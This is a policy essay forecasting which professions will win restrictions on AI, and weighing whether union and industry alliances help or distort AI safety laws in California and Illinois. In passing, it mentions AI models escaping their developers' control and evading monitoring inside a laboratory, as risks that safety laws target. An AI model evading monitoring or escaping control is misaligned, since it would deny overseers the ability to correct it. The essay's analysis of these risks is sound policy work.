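Software scores 2 for pushing for AI restrictions and only 1 for winning them. Anyone may write software without a license. When American engineering boards offered a licensing exam for software engineers, only 81 people took it over five sittings, and the boards dropped it in 2019. Faulty code can kill people in a hospital or an aircraft but usually does not, so safety gets 1 point. Employers can move the work abroad, and customers already use programs that AI helped to write.

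Forecasters mostly agree with this score. In Metaculus' *Software Developers*, Nathan Metzger gives developers "virtually no chance of legal protections". Adonis da Silva also rates their chance among the lowest but does not rule protections out, because the circumstances are unprecedented.

Fear of losing one's job is a poor predictor of political action. In a survey of workers in four countries, *What is Work For?* (2026) found that 40 per cent of white-collar workers thought AI or automation at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers. Yet software developers lack the kind of contract against automation that dockworkers have.

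People without an organisation may resist at work instead. In a June 2026 survey of 1,005 employed Americans, half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, according to Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026). Resistance can slow an employer down, but it does not create a rule that binds its competitors.

### Ten sectors compared

The numbers in each sum follow the order of the questions above.

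| Sector | Will it push? (of 6) | Can it win? (of 8) | Instrument it is likely to seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 | Contract clauses, human-presence rules |
| Airline pilots | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 7 | Keeping the two-pilot rule |
| Rail crews | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 7 | Keeping the two-person crew rule |
| Shop cashiers | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | Local staffing rules |
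| Call-centre workers | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | A customer's right to reach a person |
| Teachers | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 | A qualified teacher for every class |
| Accountants | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 | A human signature on audits |
| Insurance adjusters | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, but unorganised | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | Human approval before a claim is refused |
| Radiologists | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 7 | A doctor's signature on each report |
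| Estate agents | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 | Licence rules, control of listings |

Nurses are the most likely both to push for restrictions and to win them. Hospitals use AI to monitor patients and help decide who needs care first. *Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Kaiser Permanente's advice-line nurses say both are making patient care worse. In 2025, Oregon barred AI from using the title of nurse, and MultiState lists nursing among the fields to which AI licensing bills are spreading. Forecasters on Metaculus expect the number of registered nurses to grow by 13.2 per cent, so the nurses' campaign seems to be less about job numbers than about who makes decisions and how employers watch staff.

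Pilots and rail crews already have the rules they want. Airliners need two pilots, and most American trains need two crew members. The Air Line Pilots Association, which represents about 80,000 pilots in the United States and Canada, campaigns to keep the second pilot. In 2025 the European aviation regulator concluded that nobody could yet show that flying with one pilot at the controls during the cruise was as safe as flying with two. That finding supports the pilots' safety case, even though they also have an interest in protecting their jobs. Driverless trains have gone a little further. In January 2025, American regulators approved a trial of self-propelled freight wagons in Georgia despite objections from rail unions.

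Machines already do the work of cashiers and call-centre workers, and no licensing requirement protects these jobs. The workers are likely to campaign for restrictions anyway, and to need allies. In 2025 a grocery workers' union won an ordinance in Long Beach, California, that requires at least one employee for every three self-checkout machines. The union argued that understaffed stores attracted theft and violence. Some supermarkets closed their self-checkouts instead of adding staff, which may have benefited cashiers just as much.

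The Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre workers, backs the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025. The bill would require companies to disclose their use of AI and to transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. Many customers also want to be able to reach a person, and Spain passed a law in December 2025 that lets customers ask for a human agent. But this right protects jobs only to the extent that customers use it. If one caller in ten asked for a person, a company could still replace most of its call-centre staff.

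Teachers have unions in nearly every district but are divided over AI. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. The same year, Pennsylvania rejected an online school that planned to use AI to teach academic subjects in two hours a day. Researchers rate teachers as highly exposed to AI, but Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* predicts only a mild decline in teaching jobs, because parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. If more schools try to teach without one, teachers will probably defend existing qualification rules.

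Accountants, radiologists and estate agents have strong associations, but none of the three has run a prominent campaign to keep AI out, and their members can profit from it. Software already prepares tax returns and keeps books, and the partners who own accounting firms keep the savings. Since 2025, Ohio and many other states have made it easier to qualify as an accountant, because too few people were entering the profession. About three-quarters of the AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised are for radiology. Most of these devices help radiologists read more scans, and the radiologists' professional college has set up a scheme to recognise hospitals that use AI well. Estate agents use AI to write listings and answer enquiries, and their national association has mostly advised them on how to use it.

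Insurance adjusters decide how much an insurer pays after a crash or a storm. Insurers increasingly use AI to estimate damage from photographs. Most adjusters have no union, but they could still gain from rules that others want. Florida legislators considered a bill in 2025 that would have required a qualified person to make the decision before an insurer denied a claim. According to Healthesystems, bills in Georgia and Iowa would stop health insurers from leaving denials to AI alone. These bills mostly serve doctors and patients.

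Most of the unionised groups will probably use contracts before they seek laws. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a European study of service-sector unions in which 20 per cent had a collective agreement on AI and 42 per cent were discussing or negotiating over it. The American journalists' union had AI clauses in more than three dozen newsroom agreements by May 2025.

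### Checking the scores against past cases

The method should at least fit the groups that have already acted.

| Group | Push | Win | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers in Massachusetts | 6 | 7 | The governor dropped her plan for driverless cars |
| Therapists in Illinois | 5 | 7 | The state reserved therapy for licensed people |
| Therapists in California | 5 | 7 | A bill passed, but the governor vetoed it |
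| Doctors | 3 | 7 | They sought oversight of AI and mostly relied on existing law |
| Lawyers | 4 | 6 | They mainly made rules for their own members |
| Truck drivers in California | 6 | 8 | They lost the state's ban on driverless trucks in 2026 |
| Dockworkers | 6 | 4 | They won limits by contract |
| Actors | 4 | 2 | They won consent and pay by contract |

The push scores fit well, but the win scores fit less well. California's truck drivers have the highest possible win score but lost because a state agency made the decision. Therapists in Illinois and California have the same win score but got opposite results. The scores don't account for who makes the decision, which is hard to predict years ahead.

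Dockworkers and actors did better than expected from their win scores because they could strike and did not need a law. The win score is therefore useful only as a forecast of laws and regulations.

The good fit of the push scores is weak evidence, because the questions were chosen with these cases in mind. Knowing that lawyers had not pushed to restrict chatbots makes it easy to decide that lawyers share in the gains. Someone who did not know the outcomes might score several groups differently. Only predictions of future events can test the method properly.

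### What could upset the forecast

Incumbents may come to own the technology or lose their share of it. Radiologists have little reason to resist AI while it helps them earn more. If hospitals bought systems that read ordinary X-rays without a radiologist, and paid radiologists only for difficult cases, the scores for threat and for having no share in the gains would both rise to 2, raising the push score from 3 to 6. Radiologists could then start using their strong legal position.

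Employers and workers in the same industry may also take opposite sides. Nurses want limits on AI that many hospitals oppose, and pharmacy owners welcome tools that their employees distrust. One side of a divided industry can still campaign loudly, but legislators then hear from the other side too, as they did when California's hospitals and doctors opposed the therapists' bill.

Customers may adopt AI before incumbents organise. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports on Simon Friis and James Riley's survey of 2,357 American adults about samples from 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with present AI, and 58 per cent if AI clearly did the job better and more cheaply. Support did not rise for a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, because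 people thought it wrong to use AI there however well it performed. By contrast, people were more willing to accept the automation of cashiers' work than the technology could yet justify.

These answers concern hypothetical machines, and people may feel differently when a neighbour loses a job to one. They still suggest that arguments based on AI's mistakes will become less persuasive as the mistakes become rarer. Nurses and teachers may do better in the long run by arguing that people want care from a person. A serious accident could make the argument from mistakes persuasive again for a time, especially in aviation.

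Finally, a national law could preempt state restrictions. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but AI companies have kept asking Congress for national rules. Preemption would hurt nurses and teachers most, since they rely on the states. It would matter less to pilots and rail crews, whose main rules are already federal. The effect would depend largely on whether Congress let states keep their traditional power to license professions. The R Street Institute notes that the share of American workers who need a licence rose from 5 per cent in 1960 to 25 per cent by 2020, so many groups have an interest in the states keeping that power.

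### What other forecasters expect

In *Managing the AI Backlash* (2023), the economist Edoardo Campanella expected many professions to join forces on general rules, such as data regulation, ethical standards or taxes on capital. But he thought the fiercest reactions would stay within particular professions, because the threat differs so much between them.

The second part of his forecast has held up well. Therapists, drivers and actors have each fought mainly for their own work, and doctors have insisted on making the final decisions, as he predicted. Workers in different occupations have shown less sign of uniting. California's unions came closest when they jointly urged the governor to sign AI workplace bills, as CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026) reports. In the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, speeches about AI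 and work still made up less than 1 per cent of all speeches in 2026.

Campanella also expected a stronger backlash in Europe, where professional bodies descend from guilds, than in the United States, but so far American states have passed some of the strictest laws. His main historical example, that scribes' guilds kept the printing press from wide use until the eighteenth century, is wrong, since printers were working in more than 200 European towns by 1500.

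Some Metaculus forecasters expect lawyers to get more protection than the scores imply. In Metaculus' *Lawyers and Law Clerks*, Yann Riviere sees a "strong chance" that lawyers will be among the first professions completely protected from AI, because so many politicians are lawyers. Yet the platform's combined forecast is that the number of lawyers and law clerks will fall by 12.7 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for unprotected software developers. Both forecasts could be right, because partners in law firms can defend licensing rules while using AI in place of junior lawyers, a division Campanella also foresaw.

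Lauri Lovén, a computer scientist at the University of Oulu, expects the licences to come under attack. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), he argues that professionals will keep charging for scarce judgement after AI has made most judgement cheap, and he calls the resulting profits "politically unstable". If an accountant charges $1,000 to sign work that AI produced for $20, some of the fee pays for accepting legal responsibility, but customers who know the cost of the work have a strong reason to demand change. If Lovén is right, licences will protect professions well at first but less well later. The scores don't include this effect, so they are less reliable beyond the next few years.

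### Six predictions

Three of these predictions are that nothing will change, which is usually the safer forecast, so the predictions about nurses, pharmacists and cashiers are better tests of the method. The percentages are judgements, not calculations.

1. During 2027, at least two more American states will pass laws that stop AI from calling itself a nurse or from making decisions reserved for nurses (70 per cent). If fewer do, the scores have overrated the nurses' power in legislatures, though their unions may still win contracts.
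2. By the end of 2028, at least one American state will adopt a law or regulation that mentions AI and requires a pharmacist to make the final check of a prescription (60 per cent). The clearest evidence against the method would be a state that let AI make that check alone, outside a trial, without organised opposition from pharmacists.
3. During 2027, at least one more American city or state will require stores to staff their self-checkouts, but no state will ban the machines (75 per cent). A state ban would show that customers' familiarity with a technology protects it less than the scores assume.
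4. By the end of 2028, Congress will not have limited companies' freedom to replace call-centre workers with AI (90 per cent). If it does, customers' dislike of talking to machines can make up for a workforce's weak legal position.
5. By the end of 2028, no American state will require a licence to write ordinary commercial software (97 per cent). A successful campaign by developers would count heavily against the method, since it gives them almost no chance.
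6. By the end of 2029, neither American nor European regulators will let passenger airliners fly with only one pilot at the controls during the cruise (95 per cent). If either does so over the pilots' objections, a strong union, an existing rule and a serious safety argument are worth less together than the scores suggest.

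## Do industry coalitions help or distort rules made for AI safety?

Nurses, cashiers and pilots will mostly ask for limits on how employers use AI in their own lines of work. Safety-motivated rules, which aim mainly to prevent serious or large-scale harm from AI, mostly cover what happens inside the companies that build it. The two kinds of rule can still have the same supporters. In 2024 the actors' union campaigned for a Californian bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. Some people who fear such catastrophes want more allies like the union, while others think these allies would use the AI safety movement's influence to pass the wrong laws.

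### Two Illinois laws compared

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois has signed both kinds of law. In August 2025 he signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which reserves therapy for licensed people, and in July 2026 he signed its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the safety act as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require a yearly independent audit.

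The safety act concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The three states define this risk almost identically, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

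| | Therapy act | Safety act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Anyone who offers therapy to the public in Illinois | Developers of the most advanced models, chiefly those with revenue above $500 million |
| Testing | No requirement | Publish how the company tests for dangerous abilities and responds to the results |
| Security | Keep clients' records confidential | Publish how the company protects unreleased models from theft or tampering |
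| Use inside the AI company | No requirement | Send the state summaries of any assessed catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
| Sale to the public | Only licensed people may conduct therapy | Publish a report with each new model |
| Incidents | No duty to report | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside check | None | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

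A company could have duties under both acts, but obeying one would do almost nothing to satisfy the other. A developer could stop offering therapy and still train a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The safety act would not treat a chatbot user's suicide as a catastrophe, because it counts only large-scale harm in a single incident.

The biggest gap concerns AI that a company never sells. A thief could steal a model before its release, or the model could evade monitoring while working in its developer's laboratory. Limits on what therapists, taxi firms or hospitals may use do not address either danger.

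Some researchers think large-scale harm could also come from the ordinary replacement of workers. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on their work and cooperation. If AI replaced people throughout society, people could lose their influence over these institutions without any single accident or attack. Rules that keep humans in their jobs could reduce this danger, but they would have to cover most of the economy. Keeping human therapists, for example, would do little if AI ran the banks, factories and ministries. The groups with the power to win such rules make up only a small part of the economy.

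### The actors' union and SB 1047

Safety groups gained their best-known ally from a threatened industry, acting, through California's SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of advanced models to share safety plans with the state's attorney general and to be able to shut their models down. The bill did not address acting jobs.

In September 2024, SAG-AFTRA and two women's organisations wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to sign the bill (The Verge, *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI*, 2024). More than 125 entertainers and executives, including the union's leaders, then signed a letter describing it as a matter of "protecting everyone" (Los Angeles Times, *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom*, 2024). The parents' group ParentsTogether Action (2024) also wrote to Newsom. Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members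 of Congress opposed the bill. Newsom said that with such a divisive bill "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, on 29 September 2024. Twelve days earlier, he had signed SAG-AFTRA's own bills on digital replicas at the union's headquarters. The union's chief negotiator had called one of them "one of our top legislative priorities", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). The safety groups got nothing that year, even though the actors got the laws that dealt with their work.

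The decision was close and the actors may have made it closer, so one veto does not show that the alliance was useless. But Newsom's stated reason for the veto should worry safety groups. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. That is an argument for regulating how AI is used, which is what threatened professions want.

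Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and required much less of developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists 56 registered supporters. Three were union bodies: the state's labour federation, its ironworkers and the service workers' union SEIU. SAG-AFTRA was not among them. The three sponsors were advocacy groups, including the Secure AI Project and the youth organisation Encode Justice.

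Organised labour gained something from SB 53. The law set up a 14-member body to plan a public computing centre for research, and reserved three of the body's seats for unions whose members AI affects. The body must also recommend how the centre can prioritise employing existing public workers.

Labour's support did not protect the bill's strongest safety provisions. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

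Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped. The Secure AI Project argued for the Illinois bill too. Its policy director testified that three leading developers had reported their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. There is little sign that a threatened profession decided the outcome in either state.

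### The case for alliances

A lower chance of catastrophe is a collective good shared by everyone, so Olson's theory predicts that few people will organise for it. Unions have already organised people for other reasons. SAG-AFTRA alone represents about 160,000 people, and it has staff, dues and famous members. A safety group that persuades such a union gains the support of an organisation that would take years to build.

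Some safety groups openly appeal to workers' fears. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to training the most powerful models, lists both job loss and extinction among AI's risks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had also backed SB 53, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The statement mentioned "human economic obsolescence" alongside human extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed both this statement and the earlier letter supporting SB 1047.

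Supporters of alliances also hope to gain time. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace argued that people who expect AI to be dangerous should seriously consider slowing it down, instead of working only on making it safe. If research can improve safeguards, delaying dangerous models gives researchers more time to do so.

But delaying the sale of AI is different from delaying its development. A state that bans AI therapy does not stop anyone from training a stronger model, and the ban may keep researchers from seeing how existing models fail in ordinary use. In 2023, AI researcher Nora Belrose objected to pausing AI on related grounds. She argued that safety research depends on experience with capable models, so a pause could hold back safeguards too.

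Restrictions might also slow development by making AI less profitable. Developers race partly because they expect large markets, and investors would pay for less computing if hospitals, courts and taxi firms could not buy the resulting systems. Suppose training budgets triple each year and rise or fall in proportion to expected revenue. If restrictions removed 5 per cent of that revenue, developers would reach each budget level about 17 days later. A six-month delay would require a loss of about 42 per cent.

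Incumbents are unlikely to keep AI out of its most important markets. Programming is one of the largest, and AI that can program could speed up its own development, but software developers have almost no means of restricting AI's use in their work. The professions that can win restrictions mostly work in markets that matter less to the race to develop AI.

The last potential benefit is legal precedent, because a court that upholds one rule on AI makes the next easier to defend. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in the case about Sewell Setzer's death, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A developer who challenged a safety law on free-speech grounds would have to address that reasoning. However, Setzer's mother brought that case, not an industry coalition, and a lawsuit over a badly justified trade restriction could produce the opposite precedent.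 Safety groups therefore have reason to choose which rules they want tested in court first.

### The case for keeping a distance

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained in *The Dial of Progress* (2023) that people argue as if society had a single dial for progress. He wants strict control of the most dangerous models and far fewer restrictions on most other technology, including everyday uses of AI. For someone with his views, a ban on AI legal advice takes away a benefit without removing the danger from advanced AI. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, argued in 2025 against trying to build a mass movement for AI safety, partly because its founders could lose control of its demands.

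Legislators also have limited time and political capital. In 2025, far more state AI laws reflected the concerns of licensed professions than addressed advanced models. A legislator who has voted to ban AI therapy may feel that the state has dealt with AI. But Illinois passed both kinds of law, so one does not always crowd out the other.

Kalkar and colleagues raise a deeper objection to the claim that the professions worry about the wrong hazard. They argue that focusing on catastrophes lets AI developers set the agenda, while more common harms get too little attention. The same model may need independent testing when an employer uses it to screen job applicants but not when someone uses it to draft emails. On this view, nurses and therapists draw attention to harms that a developer's own tests would miss. That is a good reason to test AI where people use it, but it does not justify rejecting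 a good result.

Alliances can also commit safety groups to supporting harmful rules. A group that joined the drivers in Boston or New York would have to defend excluding driverless cars, which on the available evidence injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The group might accept the additional injuries in return for help with a law against catastrophes, but the people injured would benefit only if that law passed and worked.

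Such bargains can also make later warnings less believable. Suppose that 10 of 100 new AI products are dangerous. An honest tester warns about 9 of the dangerous products and mistakenly warns about 9 of the 90 safe ones, so half of its warnings are right. A trade association that wants every rival off the market warns about all 100. Someone who cannot tell the two sources apart hears 118 warnings, of which 19 concern dangerous products, and so has reason to believe only about one in six. Safety groups can reduce this damage by publishing their evidence and opposing restrictions that have none, which helps listeners tell the sources apart.

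Finally, a large number of restrictions that protect particular trades gives AI companies a better argument for federal preemption, and Congress might override state safety laws along with the rest. The risk is real, but Congress can override some state laws and keep others. When President Trump asked his advisers in December 2025 to draft a national law overriding state AI rules, he told them to spare child-safety laws. A federal draft of June 2026, which Kalkar and colleagues describe, would override some state laws but also require audits of advanced models twice a year.

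Safety laws use preemption too. California's SB 53 overrides local rules on advanced models, and Illinois's act lets developers comply by following equivalent federal rules. Safety groups could accept a national law that replaced state audits with audits at least as strict. They would find it harder to negotiate one if they had spent years defending every state restriction, whatever its purpose.

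### Ball on a central regulator

The policy analyst Dean Ball would avoid a powerful AI agency because every threatened profession would try to influence it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the groups whose interests AI is likely to challenge. A single general-purpose regulator would give them all a "legal chokepoint". They could ask the regulator to slow AI development, for instance, or to require a licensed person to review any output that competes with licensed work. Ball accepts that these groups have a right to argue for their interests but thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

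Ball proposes that government license several private bodies to oversee AI developers. A developer that chose to join one and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete, and government would supervise them to keep them from lowering their standards to attract developers.

The record of driverless cars weakens Ball's case for preferring legislators. California's specialist agencies approved driverless taxis over union objections, while elected politicians on the East Coast gave in to similar campaigns. In medicine, the FDA authorised IDx-DR based on a trial. A central regulator can thus allow a technology that a profession would block. Ball could answer that these agencies had narrow tasks, whereas an AI agency would deal with every profession at once, and the FCC's treatment of cable shows that a specialist agency can also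 protect incumbents.

A narrow law may address his concern better than having no regulator. Under the Illinois safety act, a state agency collects reports about catastrophic risks. A lawyer or teacher who wants protection from a chatbot can ask little of that agency, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover either profession's ordinary work. The danger would grow if legislators widened the definition to include harm to jobs or professional standards.

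Under private oversight, a developer that can choose its overseer may choose a lenient one. Ball concedes that special interests threaten almost any regulation of almost any technology, and that competition between private bodies is an imperfect protection.

### Dickinson on general law

Dickinson thinks legislators should write few AI laws of any kind. He argues that the existing law of negligence, contract, fraud and crime already covers most of what AI can do, and that judges can adapt it case by case. In his view, legislators know too little about a fast-changing technology to choose the right precautions, and their rules tend to outlast the conditions that prompted them. He worries most about regulatory capture by large technology companies. One of his examples is a Mississippi law requiring social networks to verify users' ages, which led Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms,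 to stop operating in the state.

Relying on general law would not remove the professions' influence, however, because general law already includes licensing statutes. Anyone who wants to rely on existing law without favouring incumbents would have to repeal some of those statutes.

Lawsuits also give companies too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds their assets. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than its assets, so its average liability is at most $100 million a year. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives it reason to spend only a tenth of what safety is worth to everyone else.

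A second reply, from Ball, is that if criminals used AI to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one, while the developer might have little duty to prevent more.

Dickinson's point about legislators' ignorance is still a valid objection, especially to laws that give detailed instructions for building a model. It applies least to laws such as SB 53, which lets developers write their own safety plans and penalises developers who break them. Published plans and incident reports would also help judges decide whether a company had been careless.

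### DuPont and the ozone layer

A company's interests can come to align with limiting a real hazard, as happened with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It promised to stop if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, but it opposed further limits for years.

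DuPont changed its position in steps. In 1986, a year after British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, it supported an international limit on CFCs. The next year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half before the end of the century. In early March 1988 the company's chief executive told senators that the evidence did not justify deeper cuts. Later that month a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

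Historians disagree about why DuPont supported limits on CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that the company expected to profit. Substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so customers would buy them only if the law removed CFCs from the market, and DuPont was well placed to make them. Edward Parson, in a 2003 history of the treaty, gave more weight to the science and argued that the limits came before workable substitutes and caused companies to develop them. On either account, DuPont could afford to give up CFCs, which brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

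The treaty worked whichever motive mattered more, largely because of its design. It limited chemicals according to how much ozone each could destroy, so companies were free to sell substitutes that did not harm ozone. Expert panels reviewed the evidence at least every four years, and governments tightened the limits as the evidence grew stronger. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. In 2022 a United Nations assessment expected the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. The main substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments had to restrict in 2016.

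DuPont's closest counterpart today is an AI developer that could sell safer models under stricter rules, though developers' own interest in regulation is a separate question. Drivers and therapists are more like ice sellers, who would have gained from a ban on refrigerators no matter which gas the machines used.

### European limits on genetically modified crops

The European Union approved almost no new genetically modified (GM) crops between 1998 and 2004, and European farmers still grow very few. Environmental groups, organic farmers and many consumers opposed the crops. Gregory Graff, Gal Hochman and David Zilberman argued in 2009 that the restrictions also suited European pesticide makers. Some GM crops protect themselves against insects, so farmers who grow them buy less insecticide. The American company Monsanto led the new technology, while European chemical companies had large pesticide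 sales to lose.

Pesticide makers had an economic reason to favour restrictions on GM crops. A review of 147 studies by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) found that GM crops had reduced pesticide use by 37 per cent on average and raised yields by 22 per cent. But a company that gained from a restriction did not necessarily help to bring it about. Several European chemical companies were developing GM crops and wanted approval for them. Public trust in food regulators had also collapsed after 1996, when the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. That loss of trust could explain much of the opposition to GM crops, even if pesticide makers played no part in it.

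The safety argument was reasonable at first, when nobody had long experience with the crops, but it weakened as evidence accumulated. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than other foods. The European rules changed slowly, partly because they depended on how a plant had been made. Plants whose genes had been altered at random with radiation were exempt from the GM rules, but plants with similar changes made precisely by gene editing were not. In December 2025, European negotiators agreed to relax the rules for some gene-edited plants.

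Limits under the CFC treaty were based on a measured hazard and revised as evidence came in, while the European crop rules targeted a method, genetic modification. That difference affected the results more than anyone's motives did. But the cases differ in many other ways too. CFCs were dangerous, while approved GM crops have so far proved safe to eat, and a strict rule looks wise in hindsight if the danger was real. Legislators have to act on advanced AI before they know which case theirs resembles, which is a reason to choose rules that can be either tightened or loosened later.

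### When an alliance serves safety

An alliance with incumbents is most likely to help when both sides need the same clause for different reasons, as with whistleblower protection. Safety groups want employees to report dangerous practices at AI companies, and unions have long defended workers who speak out. SB 53 protects some employees, but late amendments removed protection for contractors, including auditors and the outside specialists who test models by trying to make them misbehave. Unions and safety groups could both have fought to keep those contractors covered. Nurses and other workers who see AI make mistakes could likewise help design a system for reporting those mistakes.

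As with the rules on driverless cars, it helps to ask whether safety groups' industry allies would accept the machine if it passed a fair test. An ally that says yes shares the safety groups' aim, though it may disagree about the test. If an ally says no, safety groups can still work with it on other matters, provided each side is open about its reasons.

If one bill requires safety audits and also bans AI therapy, hospitals and patients have reason to oppose the audits, and a court or governor may reject the whole bill. Separate bills reduce these risks. They also let a safety group endorse actors' demand for consent to digital replicas without endorsing every restriction a union proposes.

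Yandle's account of the bootleggers suggests watching details such as who must approve an output, who counts as qualified and who may conduct the tests. A safety group that supplies the moral argument but leaves the drafting to its industry ally may help pass a law different from the one it wanted.

### Rules that keep protection out

A performance standard is the most direct safeguard. Illinois could amend its therapy act to allow a chatbot that had matched licensed therapists in a trial with real patients, detected emergencies reliably and met the same duty of confidentiality. Therapists would still strongly influence which results counted, so the state would need to publish the standard before companies ran their trials. Otherwise, opponents could raise the standard each time a product came close to meeting it.

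Standards work less well for catastrophes, because regulators can't wait for enough catastrophes to measure how often they happen. Regulators have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a model can help with a weapon in a controlled test or whether outsiders can break into the developer's systems.

Expiry dates put the burden of proof on a restriction's supporters. A rule requiring a human driver could lapse after three years unless the regulator published evidence that the driver still prevented injuries. But organised groups are better than the public at returning to the legislature for a renewal, so an expiry date may change little unless a review is also required. Expiry dates also work poorly for some safety rules, because incident reports become more useful as they accumulate and a developer could postpone an expensive precaution if it expected the duty to lapse. Regular reviews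 suit these rules better. From 2029, for example, the Illinois agency must report each year on incidents and on any changes the safety act needs.

Independent testers can keep both incumbents and developers from judging questions in which they have a stake. The Illinois act forbids auditors and developers to have a financial interest in each other, and forbids developers to make payment depend on the audit's result. Auditors must have access to the material they reasonably need, and developers must publish the audit report with any necessary redactions.

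The main practical objection is that few people can do the audits. Jeremy Kudon of the industry group American Innovators Network said that no company in the United States was accredited to audit advanced models, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). The Secure AI Project replied that there were ways to do it. Other states have begun to build a supply of testers. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for recognition as independent verifiers, and another that requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut will try out up to five verifiers and offer a weaker form of the bargain that Ball proposed, in which a company whose system passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it.

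Kalkar and colleagues warn that the few qualified evaluators often share friends, employers and opinions with the staff of AI companies. They also propose a division of labour that would guard against incumbents, in which lawmakers decide which risks need testing and testers decide only whether a system meets the requirements. A panel of practising therapists could then advise on what good care involves without deciding whether a competitor may operate.

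Compensation deals with the loss of income directly. Suppose an AI service would save consumers $80 million a year and cost the existing workforce $50 million. A ban would protect the workers but deny consumers the $80 million. A levy that raised $50 million for the workers would protect them equally well and still leave consumers $30 million better off. It would also remove the workers' reason to exaggerate the danger, so a regulator could get more honest evidence from the people who know the work best.

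Workers have to believe that they will be compensated. In 2004 the United States ended its tobacco quotas, which had limited who could grow the crop, by promising quota holders and growers about $10 billion over ten years, funded by a levy on tobacco companies. The promise was in law before the quotas ended. New South Wales in Australia has charged about a dollar on each taxi and ride-hailing trip since 2018 to compensate owners of taxi licences. Licences and quotas have recorded owners, so it is fairly easy to decide whom to pay. It is harder to identify everyone who loses work to AI, and paying today's therapists or drivers does not help students who had planned to enter those jobs.
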